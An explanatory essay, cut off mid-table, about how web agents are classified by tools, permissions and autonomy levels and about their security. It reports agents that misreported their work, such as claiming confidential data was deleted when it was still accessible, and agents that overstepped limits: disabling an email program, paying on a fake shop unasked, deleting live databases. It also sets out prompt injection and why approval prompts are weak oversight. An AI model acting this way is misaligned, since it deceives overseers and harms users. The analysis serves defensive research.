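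Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user, then added servers from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to keep only working servers with clearly described tools. Removing duplicates and servers without stars left 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

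The same model sorted each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan with it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Examples | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
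|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Web search, database queries, reading a screen | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Calculators, planning, memory | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Logging in, clicking, editing files, sending emails | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read, but action tools, which change things, made up 65% of downloads in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

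Most of this growth came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein calls a tool narrow-purpose if it works in a restricted environment, such as one company's API, and general-purpose if it works in an unrestricted one, such as the web. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. For reading tools, 95% of downloads were confined to restricted environments. Developers who want agents to act are therefore often giving them a browser, which allows the widest range of actions.

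The trend is less certain than the percentages suggest. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and those figures count installations. Stein assumed that each installation was one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has ten tools and seven of them click or type, each installation adds seven uses of action tools, even if the developer only reads pages with it. On NPM, one of the two software registries in the study, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so a wrong label on one popular server could change the result noticeably.

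The classification also uses a single snapshot of each server's descriptions, which Stein took from 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server that began with tools for reading and later added a booking tool would therefore appear to have had the booking tool from the start. The rise in action tools shows developers moving between servers but doesn't capture changes within them.

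The study misses much of actual use because its sample leaves out companies' private tools, and its download figures omit remote servers and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat app. Software development accounts for 90% of server downloads, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures also don't show how often an agent calls a tool, what it does with a browser, or whether anyone approves the action. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, but weak evidence of how often agents do so.

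Stein also looked at payments. Servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein ranks them on a scale:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: can only view payment information
- 2: can create a payment request or link
- 3: can pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: can pay directly, for instance by sending cryptocurrency

The scale is called "payment autonomy", which is confusing given the paper's own definitions, because it ranks what the tools can do. For example, systems C and D could both use the same level 3 server, even if C asks its user before each payment and D asks nobody.

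### The line between reading and writing

Kim and colleagues make much the same distinction as Stein, between retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which make changes. The AI Agent Index also uses this distinction when it requires write access and when it separates chat systems with web search from browser agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the chat systems as mainly retrieving and summarising, and consider browser agents riskier because they can run in the background, start in response to events and make transactions directly.

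Singapore's framework draws the line elsewhere and counts searching the web as acting. (The Infocomm Media Development Authority has since revised the framework, releasing version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May.) Counting search as acting makes more sense given the framework's advice, reported in The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), that organisations should limit the tools and systems available to each agent. A coding assistant, for example, may not need web search. Although searching changes nothing, an organisation may have reason to withhold permission for it, because it brings in text from strangers and sends out whatever the agent types.

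MCP has its own labels for these differences. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) describes how a server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside its local environment. The defaults listed on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) are cautious. They treat an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes, may be unsafe to repeat and may reach outside systems. The labels are only hints. The server's developer writes them, so the specification requires software to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. This matters because some applications let the agent run tools marked read-only without asking the user.

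Honest labels have limits too, because some actions do not fit on either side of the line.

Opening a web page can disclose private data. Suppose system B looks for a hotel near a clinic and opens a web address that includes the guest's name and medical condition as search terms. A tool for fetching pages would normally count as perception or retrieval, but the site operator now has the guest's name and condition, and probably a log of the request. Nobody can reliably undo that disclosure. Kim and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require a tool call. If a model includes an address in its reply and the app loads it automatically, that request can also carry private data, so system A could leak information just by answering. Attackers can exploit this, but it also happens by accident.

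Loading a page can also change something. On some websites, following a link from an email is enough to confirm an appointment or cancel a subscription. An agent that opens every link in a message to see where it leads could do either without clicking a button.

Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. When B recommends a room, its user can check the price before booking. But if the user's company feeds B's reports into a purchasing program that books the top recommendation, that recommendation triggers a purchase, even though B's tools are the same. Testing B alone would miss this, because the ability to pay belongs to the larger system. Whether B is effectively read-only depends on what receives its output and whether that recipient can reject a recommendation.

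An agent fills in a booking form and saves it as a draft for the user to check. No hotel has accepted a booking and no money has moved, so this may be the safest place for an agent like C to stop. But if the website stores the draft in the user's account, the agent has made a lasting change outside itself, and the site operator has the guest's details. Saving the draft there would count as a write under NIST's January scope. Under MCP's labels, the tool that saves it would be neither read-only nor destructive, because it adds a record without removing one. If the browser instead keeps the draft on the user's computer, the details may not have left that computer, though the draft can look the same on screen.

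A refundable hotel booking can be reversed only if the user notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline and someone is able to cancel. The agent may have a tool for booking but none for cancelling. Even a full refund won't undo everything, since the hotel may have turned away another guest and a travelling companion may have bought a train ticket. In one example from The Star's report, an agent makes a medical appointment for the wrong date. Moving the appointment takes a minute, but the delay in treatment could do the patient lasting harm.

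MCP's "destructive" label does not cover this well, because it contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a hotel booking adds a record. A developer could honestly label a tool that makes non-refundable bookings as non-destructive. The label for tools that are safe to repeat would help a little, because an agent that retries after an error might otherwise book two rooms. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from a software project that works with MCP tools, reports a proposal for three more labels: one for tools that access private data, one for tools that send data outside and one for tools whose effects can be undone. These would cover both the refundable booking and the web address with a medical condition in it. Stein similarly suggests that future studies should sort actions by how long their effects last, how serious they are and whether they can be undone.

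**A fixed workflow with one choice.** A travel company's program searches for rooms, asks a language model to pick one, and then fills in the form and pays. Ordinary code controls every step but the choice. Many business products work this way, and Staufer and colleagues describe the 13 business agents in the Index as typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps. How much damage the model can do depends less on the order of the steps than on what the code accepts from the model. If the code accepts only a room number from a list already filtered for price and refunds, the worst result is a poor room. If the model also writes the amount to pay or the address of the payment page, an error could make the program pay any amount or send the money to anyone.

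A read/write label shows whether an action changes something, but these cases involve at least three other questions: whether the action discloses something, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens as a result.

### Seven dimensions of design

Kim and colleagues offer a fuller description. They reviewed 128 papers on the security of AI agents and set out seven dimensions along which designs vary. Each is a continuous range, but they illustrate it with three levels, from least to most flexible:

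- **Input trust:** the agent uses no outside data, data from predefined sources, or any outside data.
- **Access sensitivity:** it can reach no sensitive data, predefined sensitive data, or any sensitive data.
- **Workflow:** it is a simple chatbot, follows steps that a developer has fixed, or follows steps that the model decides.
- **Action:** it can only respond, can also retrieve information, or can also change things.
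- **Memory:** it has none, remembers within a session, or remembers across sessions.
- **Tool:** it has no tools, a known set, or access to arbitrary ones.
- **User interface:** the user sees only text, sees images in a simple web page, or works with interactive elements.

The four hypothetical systems have roughly the following levels, assuming none of them remembers anything between tasks and only C shows its user a live browser.

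| Dimension | A: one search | B: research report | C: asks before paying | D: books unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Access sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Workflow | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User interface | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

D's input trust level depends on whether it browses the web or uses a single hotel company's API. Its access sensitivity is lower than C's because D has one stored login and card, while C works in a browser where the user may also be signed in to email and a bank.

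Kim and colleagues connect the dimensions to different kinds of risk. Input trust, memory and tools determine how many openings an attacker has. Workflow affects how easily the model goes wrong or follows someone else's instructions. Access sensitivity, action and the user interface determine how bad the result can be. A single label combines exposure to attack with the harm an attack could do, while the dimensions separate them. A and B are as exposed to strangers' text as C, but a successful attack on C could do much more harm.

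Surprisingly, C matches or exceeds D on every dimension in the table, although D is the one that spends money without asking. None of the seven dimensions records whether a person approves an action, because Kim and colleagues treat approval as a defence that developers add to a design. That is reasonable in a security survey, where it helps to know how exposed a system is before any defences. But a developer who used only the seven levels would miss the main difference between C and D.

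The tool dimension also has a gap. All four systems have a known set of tools and get the same level, but C's set includes a browser, which can operate almost any website. Stein's distinction between narrow and general-purpose tools would separate a browser from a tool that only searches for rooms.

Kim and colleagues call the dimensions conceptually independent, but admit that real designs can create dependencies between them. For example, giving an agent the user's own browser increases its access to sensitive data, its ability to act and its exposure to untrusted pages all at once. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek and Kim (2026) similarly criticize researchers for usually classifying threats by a single dimension, such as the component under attack, even though the dimensions interact. Adding up the seven levels into a score would therefore be a mistake, because sensitive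 data and untrusted input are much more dangerous together than either is alone.

### Permissions instead of a label

A system's permissions are a better guide to how much harm it can do than whether it counts as an agent. Stein points out that mistaken or misaligned agents have deleted live databases because they had tools that could do it. An agent limited to reasoning tools can mislead its user, but it cannot delete anything itself. Developers can also change a system's permissions. B needs search and page fetching but no login, whether or not it is called an agent.

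A permission is informative only if it is narrow. Stein compares a tool for sending cryptocurrency, which has an obvious use and an obvious risk, with a browser, which can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Permission to use a browser covers both kinds of download. Either the user has to review each use, which becomes tiring, or developers have to make the permission depend on the context, such as the website and the amount of money involved.

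Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, had a list of approved commands for the user's computer but checked only the first word of each line, so a line could begin with a harmless command to list a folder's files and continue with one that deletes everything on the disk. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause this by planting instructions in a web page, but the model might also combine commands by itself while working on a complicated task.

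The deeper difficulty is that harm can come from a sequence of permitted actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and may send email. Either is fine on its own, but reading confidential records and then emailing someone outside the company could be a leak. They propose that a system should estimate the chance of a violation before each step from four things:

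$$p = f(\text{agent},\ \text{path so far},\ \text{next action},\ \text{state of the organisation})$$

Ordinary access control is a special case in which $f$ ignores the path. It can block email completely, but it usually cannot block email only after the agent has read something confidential. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it doesn't show how accurately anyone could estimate $p$. The problem it describes can easily arise in the hotel task, though. D may read the user's calendar and may write in the hotel's "special requests" box. If the calendar lists "chemotherapy, 9 a.m." and D asks the hotel for a quiet room because of it, D has disclosed a diagnosis through two permitted steps.

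A useful account of D's permissions would therefore list its tools, the websites it can reach, the data it can send to them and the most it can spend. Some of these limits can be enforced outside the agent. A payment card that declines anything over $200 would stop D from overspending even if the model misread the price, but it would still let D book a room that the user could not cancel.

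## Levels of autonomy

Permissions limit what a web agent can do, but they don't show how much its user decides along the way. Researchers describe this with levels of autonomy, an idea much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internal agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. The best-known scale today, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car never needs a driver.

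Several groups have since written scales for AI agents. These scales measure different things, so the same agent can be at the top of one and the bottom of another.

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role at that level.

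| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps | The hotel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, while the agent acts only on request | The user compares hotels and asks the agent to summarise a cancellation policy |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the work and can take over at any time | The user picks a neighbourhood while the agent checks prices, and either can fill in the form |
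| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent runs the search and asks whether location matters more than breakfast |
| L4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action | The agent picks a room and asks for approval to pay |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch | The agent books a room and the user finds it in the log |

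An L3 agent asks what the user wants from a hotel room, while an L4 agent chooses a room and asks the user to approve or reject it.

System C, which asks before paying, is at L4, and system D, which books unattended, is at L5. System B only writes a report, but it is also at L5 if its user cannot steer it while it works. The agent that Feng and colleagues use to illustrate L5 also writes a report.

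A "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent. If a general travel assistant hands the hotel task to a specialised booking agent, the assistant is the booking agent's user and may be the one that approves the payment. An L4 rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a person approved any of the agent's actions.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They illustrate this by asking one agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and computer each time. At L1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L5 it finds data, writes code to analyse it and delivers a finished report. A very capable agent can work at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can work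 alone if the job is simple enough.

The claim is convincing for lowering autonomy, because a developer can make any agent stop and ask. Raising autonomy is harder. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools, long-term memory and a scheduler. The agents could check in every 30 minutes and schedule their own work, but rarely did so without explicit instructions. They kept asking people for detailed directions, including one agent that the researchers had told to act autonomously. The scheduler was unreliable for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the researchers did not see the agents take more initiative after fixing it.

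Feng and colleagues also propose a test for autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, and it partly brings capability back in. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without any help. If its score reaches a threshold $T$, it is at L5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with more help each time, starting with approvals and then adding advice, until it passes. In effect,

$$\text{level} = \max\{\ell : \text{score}(\ell) \geq T\},$$

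where $\text{score}(\ell)$ is the agent's score with the kind of help that a user gives at level $\ell$. Two agents with identical rules about when to ask could get different levels because one is better at the tasks. Raising $T$ could also lower an agent's level without any change to the agent.

### Autonomy certificates

The same essay suggests a practical use for the levels. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Certification would take four steps:

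1. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level.
2. The third party, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the third party issues the certificate. Other developers and agents can read it in the agent's metadata.
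4. If the developer changes the agent's tools or environment, the certificate has to be renewed, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

Certificates could help testers focus on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on when and how L2 and L3 agents ask for help. They could also help developers who combine several agents. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

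Web agents would be difficult to certify. Their environment includes every site they visit, and site operators change their pages without telling the agent's developer. A certificate limited to the tested sites would soon be out of date, but one for the whole web would be based on a tiny sample of it.

A certificate would also show only that an agent behaves at a certain level, not that it is safe. An L4 agent should ask before taking consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions those are. For instance, it might ask before paying $189 but not before giving the hotel a travelling companion's date of birth.

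### Scales based on what the system can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE's levels of driving automation to rank systems by how much of the work they can do alone. At A.0, a system can only act as its user dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 several, while the user stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend.

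A car's only task is driving, and engineers can specify the roads and weather in which it can drive itself. The driving analogy is weaker for a general web agent, which has no fixed list of tasks, so it is unclear what "most tasks" covers. D could reach A.4 simply because its developer built it only to book hotels.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the same driving levels to companies' computer systems, but also accounts for how serious an action is. At its Level 3, a system performs actions of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to a person. At Level 4, the highest, it can also perform highly important actions, but only within a bounded domain and subject to a rule about reversibility. An agent that made non-refundable bookings would be hard to fit into even Level 4.

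Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, has six levels, each with an example:

- **L0:** a factory arm that repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing
- **L1:** a grammar checker that suggests corrections
- **L2:** a robot vacuum that cleans a room alone but needs help with new obstacles
- **L3:** a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding
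- **L4:** a warehouse robot that works continuously but lets supervisors override it
- **L5:** a digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without oversight

Mirsky's L3 systems differ from L2 systems in that they recognise their own limits and decide when to hand control back to a person. On a hotel site, an L2 agent might get stuck because it can't operate the calendar. An L3 agent would notice that the cancellation terms contradict each other and ask its user about them before going on, even though it could easily have continued.

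More autonomy can thus mean asking for help more often. Mirsky also argues that agents should sometimes disobey, like a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic.

### One system, several levels

Two ratings of OpenClaw's autonomy differ widely. Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, rate their OpenClaw agents L2 on Mirsky's scale. These agents could send email, manage files and run commands on their machines, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. One had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its email program. In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) rate OpenClaw as high as L4 on a five-level scale from the European think tank Interface, because its design allows an agent to break down a complex goal and carry it out from start to finish.

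These ratings are compatible because Li and colleagues rated what OpenClaw's design makes possible, while Shapira and colleagues rated how well particular agents judged their own limits. Together, the ratings describe an agent that can work through a long task alone but may not notice when it should stop. That combination is worrying, and a reader who saw only "L2" or only "L4" would miss it.

The hypothetical systems' levels also differ from scale to scale. The table adds an OECD scale as Lassiter and Bent present it. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

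| Scale | B: research report | C: asks before paying | D: books unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (L1 to L5) | L5 | L4 | L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) | A.4 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Mirsky (L0 to L5) | L2, or L3 if it recognises its limits | L2, or L3 if it recognises its limits | L2, or L3 if it recognises its limits |
| OECD (none, low, medium, high) | None | Low for the payment, medium for other steps that the user can stop | High |

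B is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because nobody directs it while it works, but at the bottom of the OECD's because it only makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. The OECD's scale is the only one in the table that easily gives C's payment a different level from C's other actions.

The same word can also mean different things on different scales. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues that is based on the AI's role instead of the user's. Its second level is "consultant", where the AI gives substantial help when a person asks for it. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for their third level, where the user is the consultant. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertisement for a "Level 3 agent" unless the company also names the scale.

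### How the AI Agent Index rates real products

Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, applied the L1 to L5 scale to the 30 products in the AI Agent Index.

| Type of product | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | L1 to L3 | They carry out one set of actions, then wait for the next message |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | Users have few chances to step in during a task |
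| Business agents during design | L1 to L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits, often with AI assistance |
| Business agents after deployment | L3 to L5 | Events such as a new email can start them without anyone involved |

Many products cover several levels. In a single chat product, ordinary conversation may be at L1 and a long research job at L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser is at L4 to L5 and, according to the Index, continues without such approvals once it has started. HubSpot's business agents are at L1 to L3 while a customer sets them up, but at L5 when events trigger them.

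A level therefore applies to a particular mode of a product, and sometimes to a single task. Staufer and colleagues warn that people using ChatGPT Agent may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions, because the same chat box handles both questions and purchases.

For each product, the researchers rated the most capable version that a customer could easily set up, so a company that keeps every approval step switched on may have a less autonomous agent than the rating suggests.

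Some products may also give users less control than L5 requires. At L5, Feng and colleagues' observer has an off-switch, but the Index found documented ways to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents. It found no documented way to stop four agents that can run autonomously, including HubSpot's. On some business platforms, users can only stop all agents at once.

### Forty steps and one approval

Suppose system C takes 40 steps to book a room and asks for approval only at the last one: "Pay $189 to the Harbour Hotel?" A user who reads only that question does not see what the system did in the first 39 steps.

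| Steps | What C does | What the user doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Searches and sorts the results | Which sites it skipped, and whether the top result was an advertisement |
| 6–17 | Reads hotel pages and takes notes | Cheaper rooms it rejected, terms missing from its notes, and any text on the pages that influenced its choice |
| 18–22 | Chooses dates and a room | The bed type, the cancellation deadline and the cookies it accepted |
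| 23–33 | Creates an account and fills in the form | The phone number, the companion's name, the special request and the box it ticked for marketing emails |
| 34–39 | Goes through checkout | The terms it agreed to, the insurance it added and the card details it saved |

The user could watch the browser throughout, but that might take as much effort as booking the room themselves. By step 40, the agent may already have given the hotel the companion's details, and the user can't get them back by refusing to pay.

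A simple model shows what the approval can and can't do. Let $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ causes harm by itself and $h_i$ the cost of that harm. Let $r$ be the chance that the user refuses a bad payment. The expected loss is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{39} p_i h_i + p_{40}(1 - r)h_{40}.$$

If C picks the wrong dates at step 20, the mistake belongs in the last term because it does no harm until the user pays. A perfectly attentive user, with $r = 1$, removes that term but leaves the sum over the other 39 steps unchanged.

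Two agents can both ask only at payment and still expose the user to very different losses.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The user's own, signed in to email and a travel account | A fresh one that can open only three hotel chains' sites |
| Personal details within reach | Everything in those accounts | The guest's name and email address |
| Card | $5,000 limit | Single-use, $200 limit |
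| Approval request | Hotel and price | Hotel, price, dates, cancellation terms and details already sent |
| Autonomy level | L4 | L4 |
| Most that a mistaken approval can cost | $5,000 | $200 |

If the developer removed the approval step from the second design, the agent would rise to L5, but the user could still lose at most $200 on the card. By this measure, the more autonomous agent would be much safer than the first design, which asks permission.

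### Whether approval keeps users in control

An approval request protects users only if they refuse bad actions. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve everything, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that careless approval is common. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that 1,053 paid developers, who did not know what the study was testing, took part in sessions where one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions so that users have to approve fewer of them, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

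Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default on most plans. Testers paid to complete a session may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. The 89% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands auto mode would block. Willison accepts that constant approval requests are a poor safeguard, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He also points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

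The result may not apply to shopping. Users may catch a wrong price more often than a harmful command, because most people understand "Pay $1,890", while a dangerous command can look like any other line of code. They could still miss a bad cancellation policy, especially if the request doesn't include it.

Approval rates alone are less informative. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests, which could mean that users barely read the requests or that most requests are fine. Planting a request that users should refuse, as Anthropic did, is a much better test.

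Experienced users tend to give agents more autonomy than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each action to watching for problems.

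That is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. A turn without approvals can contain many more actions, so interruptions per turn could rise even if interruptions per action fell. The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped. The most common reason Claude identified for interruptions was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

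Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This resembles the ability that Mirsky requires at L3, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

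People seem to be less involved when agents do more complex tasks. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand because of its privacy rules.

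Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. This suits programming, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, because a developer can often undo a bad edit. It works less well for web agents, because a payment or a submitted form can take effect before anyone can stop it. A person therefore has to decide on those steps beforehand.

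Supervision also depends on accurate information. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make Shapira and colleagues' agents fail, and in several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted this. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An observer who relied on the agent's own account would have had no reason to use the off-switch. Similarly, in a separate study by Shome and colleagues, many users of the browser agent Operator did not notice that it had stopped working.

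So approval can keep users in control of a particular decision, as long as requests are rare and include what the user needs to know. It gives them no control over the steps between requests, and the planted command suggests that many people will approve a bad action if it appears among routine ones.

### A shared vocabulary and its gaps

The best argument for levels is that they give people a short way to describe how an agent involves its user. "L4" means that someone will have to answer the agent's questions but won't do the planning. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* points out that the SAE's levels have helped regulators and car companies in this way, and both TrustX and the Index use Feng and colleagues' scale rather than one of their own. A common scale also lets researchers track whether products are becoming more autonomous from year to year.

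The main objection to levels is that they leave out the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the environment it works in. TrustX calls for stricter controls at higher levels, so B, at L5, would face stricter controls than C, at L4, even though only C can spend money. In a similar example from Feng and colleagues, an L5 agent earns money by itself and an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do the same. They accept that the two pose similar risks in practice.

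Anthropic's data shows the same mismatch. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are Claude's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but they fit the difference between B and C.

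Feng and colleagues can reply that they left these things out on purpose. A scale that combined autonomy with access could not show that a developer had changed one but not the other. Their certificates would list an agent's tools and environment alongside its level of autonomy. Li and colleagues also treat autonomy separately, as one of six axes for comparing agent platforms. The other axes include security, tools and where the agent runs.

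The objection is therefore strongest against using the level alone. A policy that required extra safeguards only at L5 would cover a research assistant that can't buy anything, but not an agent that has access to the user's email and saved cards and shows a single confirmation box.

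## Hostile web content and data that crosses between sites

Strangers write much of what a web agent reads, whereas a company's internal agent that looks up orders in one database reads mostly what the company's own staff and software wrote. A single web page can also have many authors. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements showing third parties on 92% of web pages, with 66 of them on the median site among the thousand most popular. A hotel's page might combine its own description with guests' reviews, an advertisement, a map and another company's payment form. The hotel may not know everyone whose content the page loads, and a user may approve every payment the agent makes without knowing whose words led to it.

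### Orders and page content in one stream

The model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the page's contents together, and cannot reliably distinguish which text it should follow as instructions.

An agent that reads a hotel review can also submit forms, and instructions in the review may lead it to submit one. A browser doesn't have this problem, because it limits what each part of a page can do. The text of a review cannot submit a form, whatever its content. Iqbal compares the agent to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

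In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions somewhere the agent is likely to read, such as a review, an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or to the agent, and the text may be invisible to a human visitor. Websites screen what visitors post for hidden code, but this screening doesn't catch injections written in ordinary prose.

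Agents that use only an API are easier to protect than browser agents. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that an API agent can plan from the descriptions of its tools before it reads any outside data. A browser agent has to look at the page to find the "Book now" button, which also exposes it to the reviews on that page and any hostile instructions in them.

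### Pages that deceive without giving orders

A fake hotel site can mislead an agent with a false price, a false cancellation policy, or a design that hides the cheaper room, even if none of its text is addressed to an AI system. The agent then does what its user asked, but relies on misleading information.

Iqbal describes a test in which researchers told Perplexity's Comet browser to order an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site. In some runs, the agent paid within seconds, using a stored card and address, without checking with the user. This shows that the failure can happen, but "some runs" is too vague to show how often. People fall for fake shops too, but they have a chance to notice an odd web address or an unlikely price before paying.

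An agent can also repeat false information long after the user has left the page it came from. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user opens a phishing page that imitates a bank and lists a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the fake at the time. Weeks later, when the user asks for the bank's number, the agent may find the false one in its chat history and no longer know where it came from. In a harmless test, the researchers saw Comet reuse content from earlier pages. They had shown it a series of pages about a fictional Alice, and it later combined the animals she liked from all of them into one answer.

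Injection and deception overlap. An advertisement that reads "guests must confirm their card here" is both a false statement and an instruction. The difference still matters to developers, because a filter that looks for hidden instructions won't catch a fake shop with a convincing price list. Fake shops require other safeguards, such as a list of approved sites or a confirmation that shows the user which site will receive the money.

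### The same-origin policy

Browsers have had a rule since 1995 to keep websites away from each other's data. It is why a person can visit a dubious site in one tab while signed in to a bank in another. An origin is the combination of three parts of a page's address:

$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}, \text{host name}, \text{port}).$$

The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host. A script running on page $w_k$ may read data belonging to page $w_s$ only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. The http and https versions of the same page have different origins because their schemes differ.

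The policy restricts automated transfers, but not those a person chooses to make, such as copying their address from an email into a hotel's form. An agent falls between the two cases. It can read the email, keep the contents in its history and type them into the hotel's page without running a script on either site. The policy still works as designed, but it doesn't cover this kind of transfer.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

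Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested how seven browser products handle the boundary between sites. In late January and early February 2026, they hosted test pages on two domains, embedded pages from one in frames on the other, and asked each agent to read and type. They tested ChatGPT Atlas in two modes.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Types when the user asks | Types when the page instructs it |
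|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
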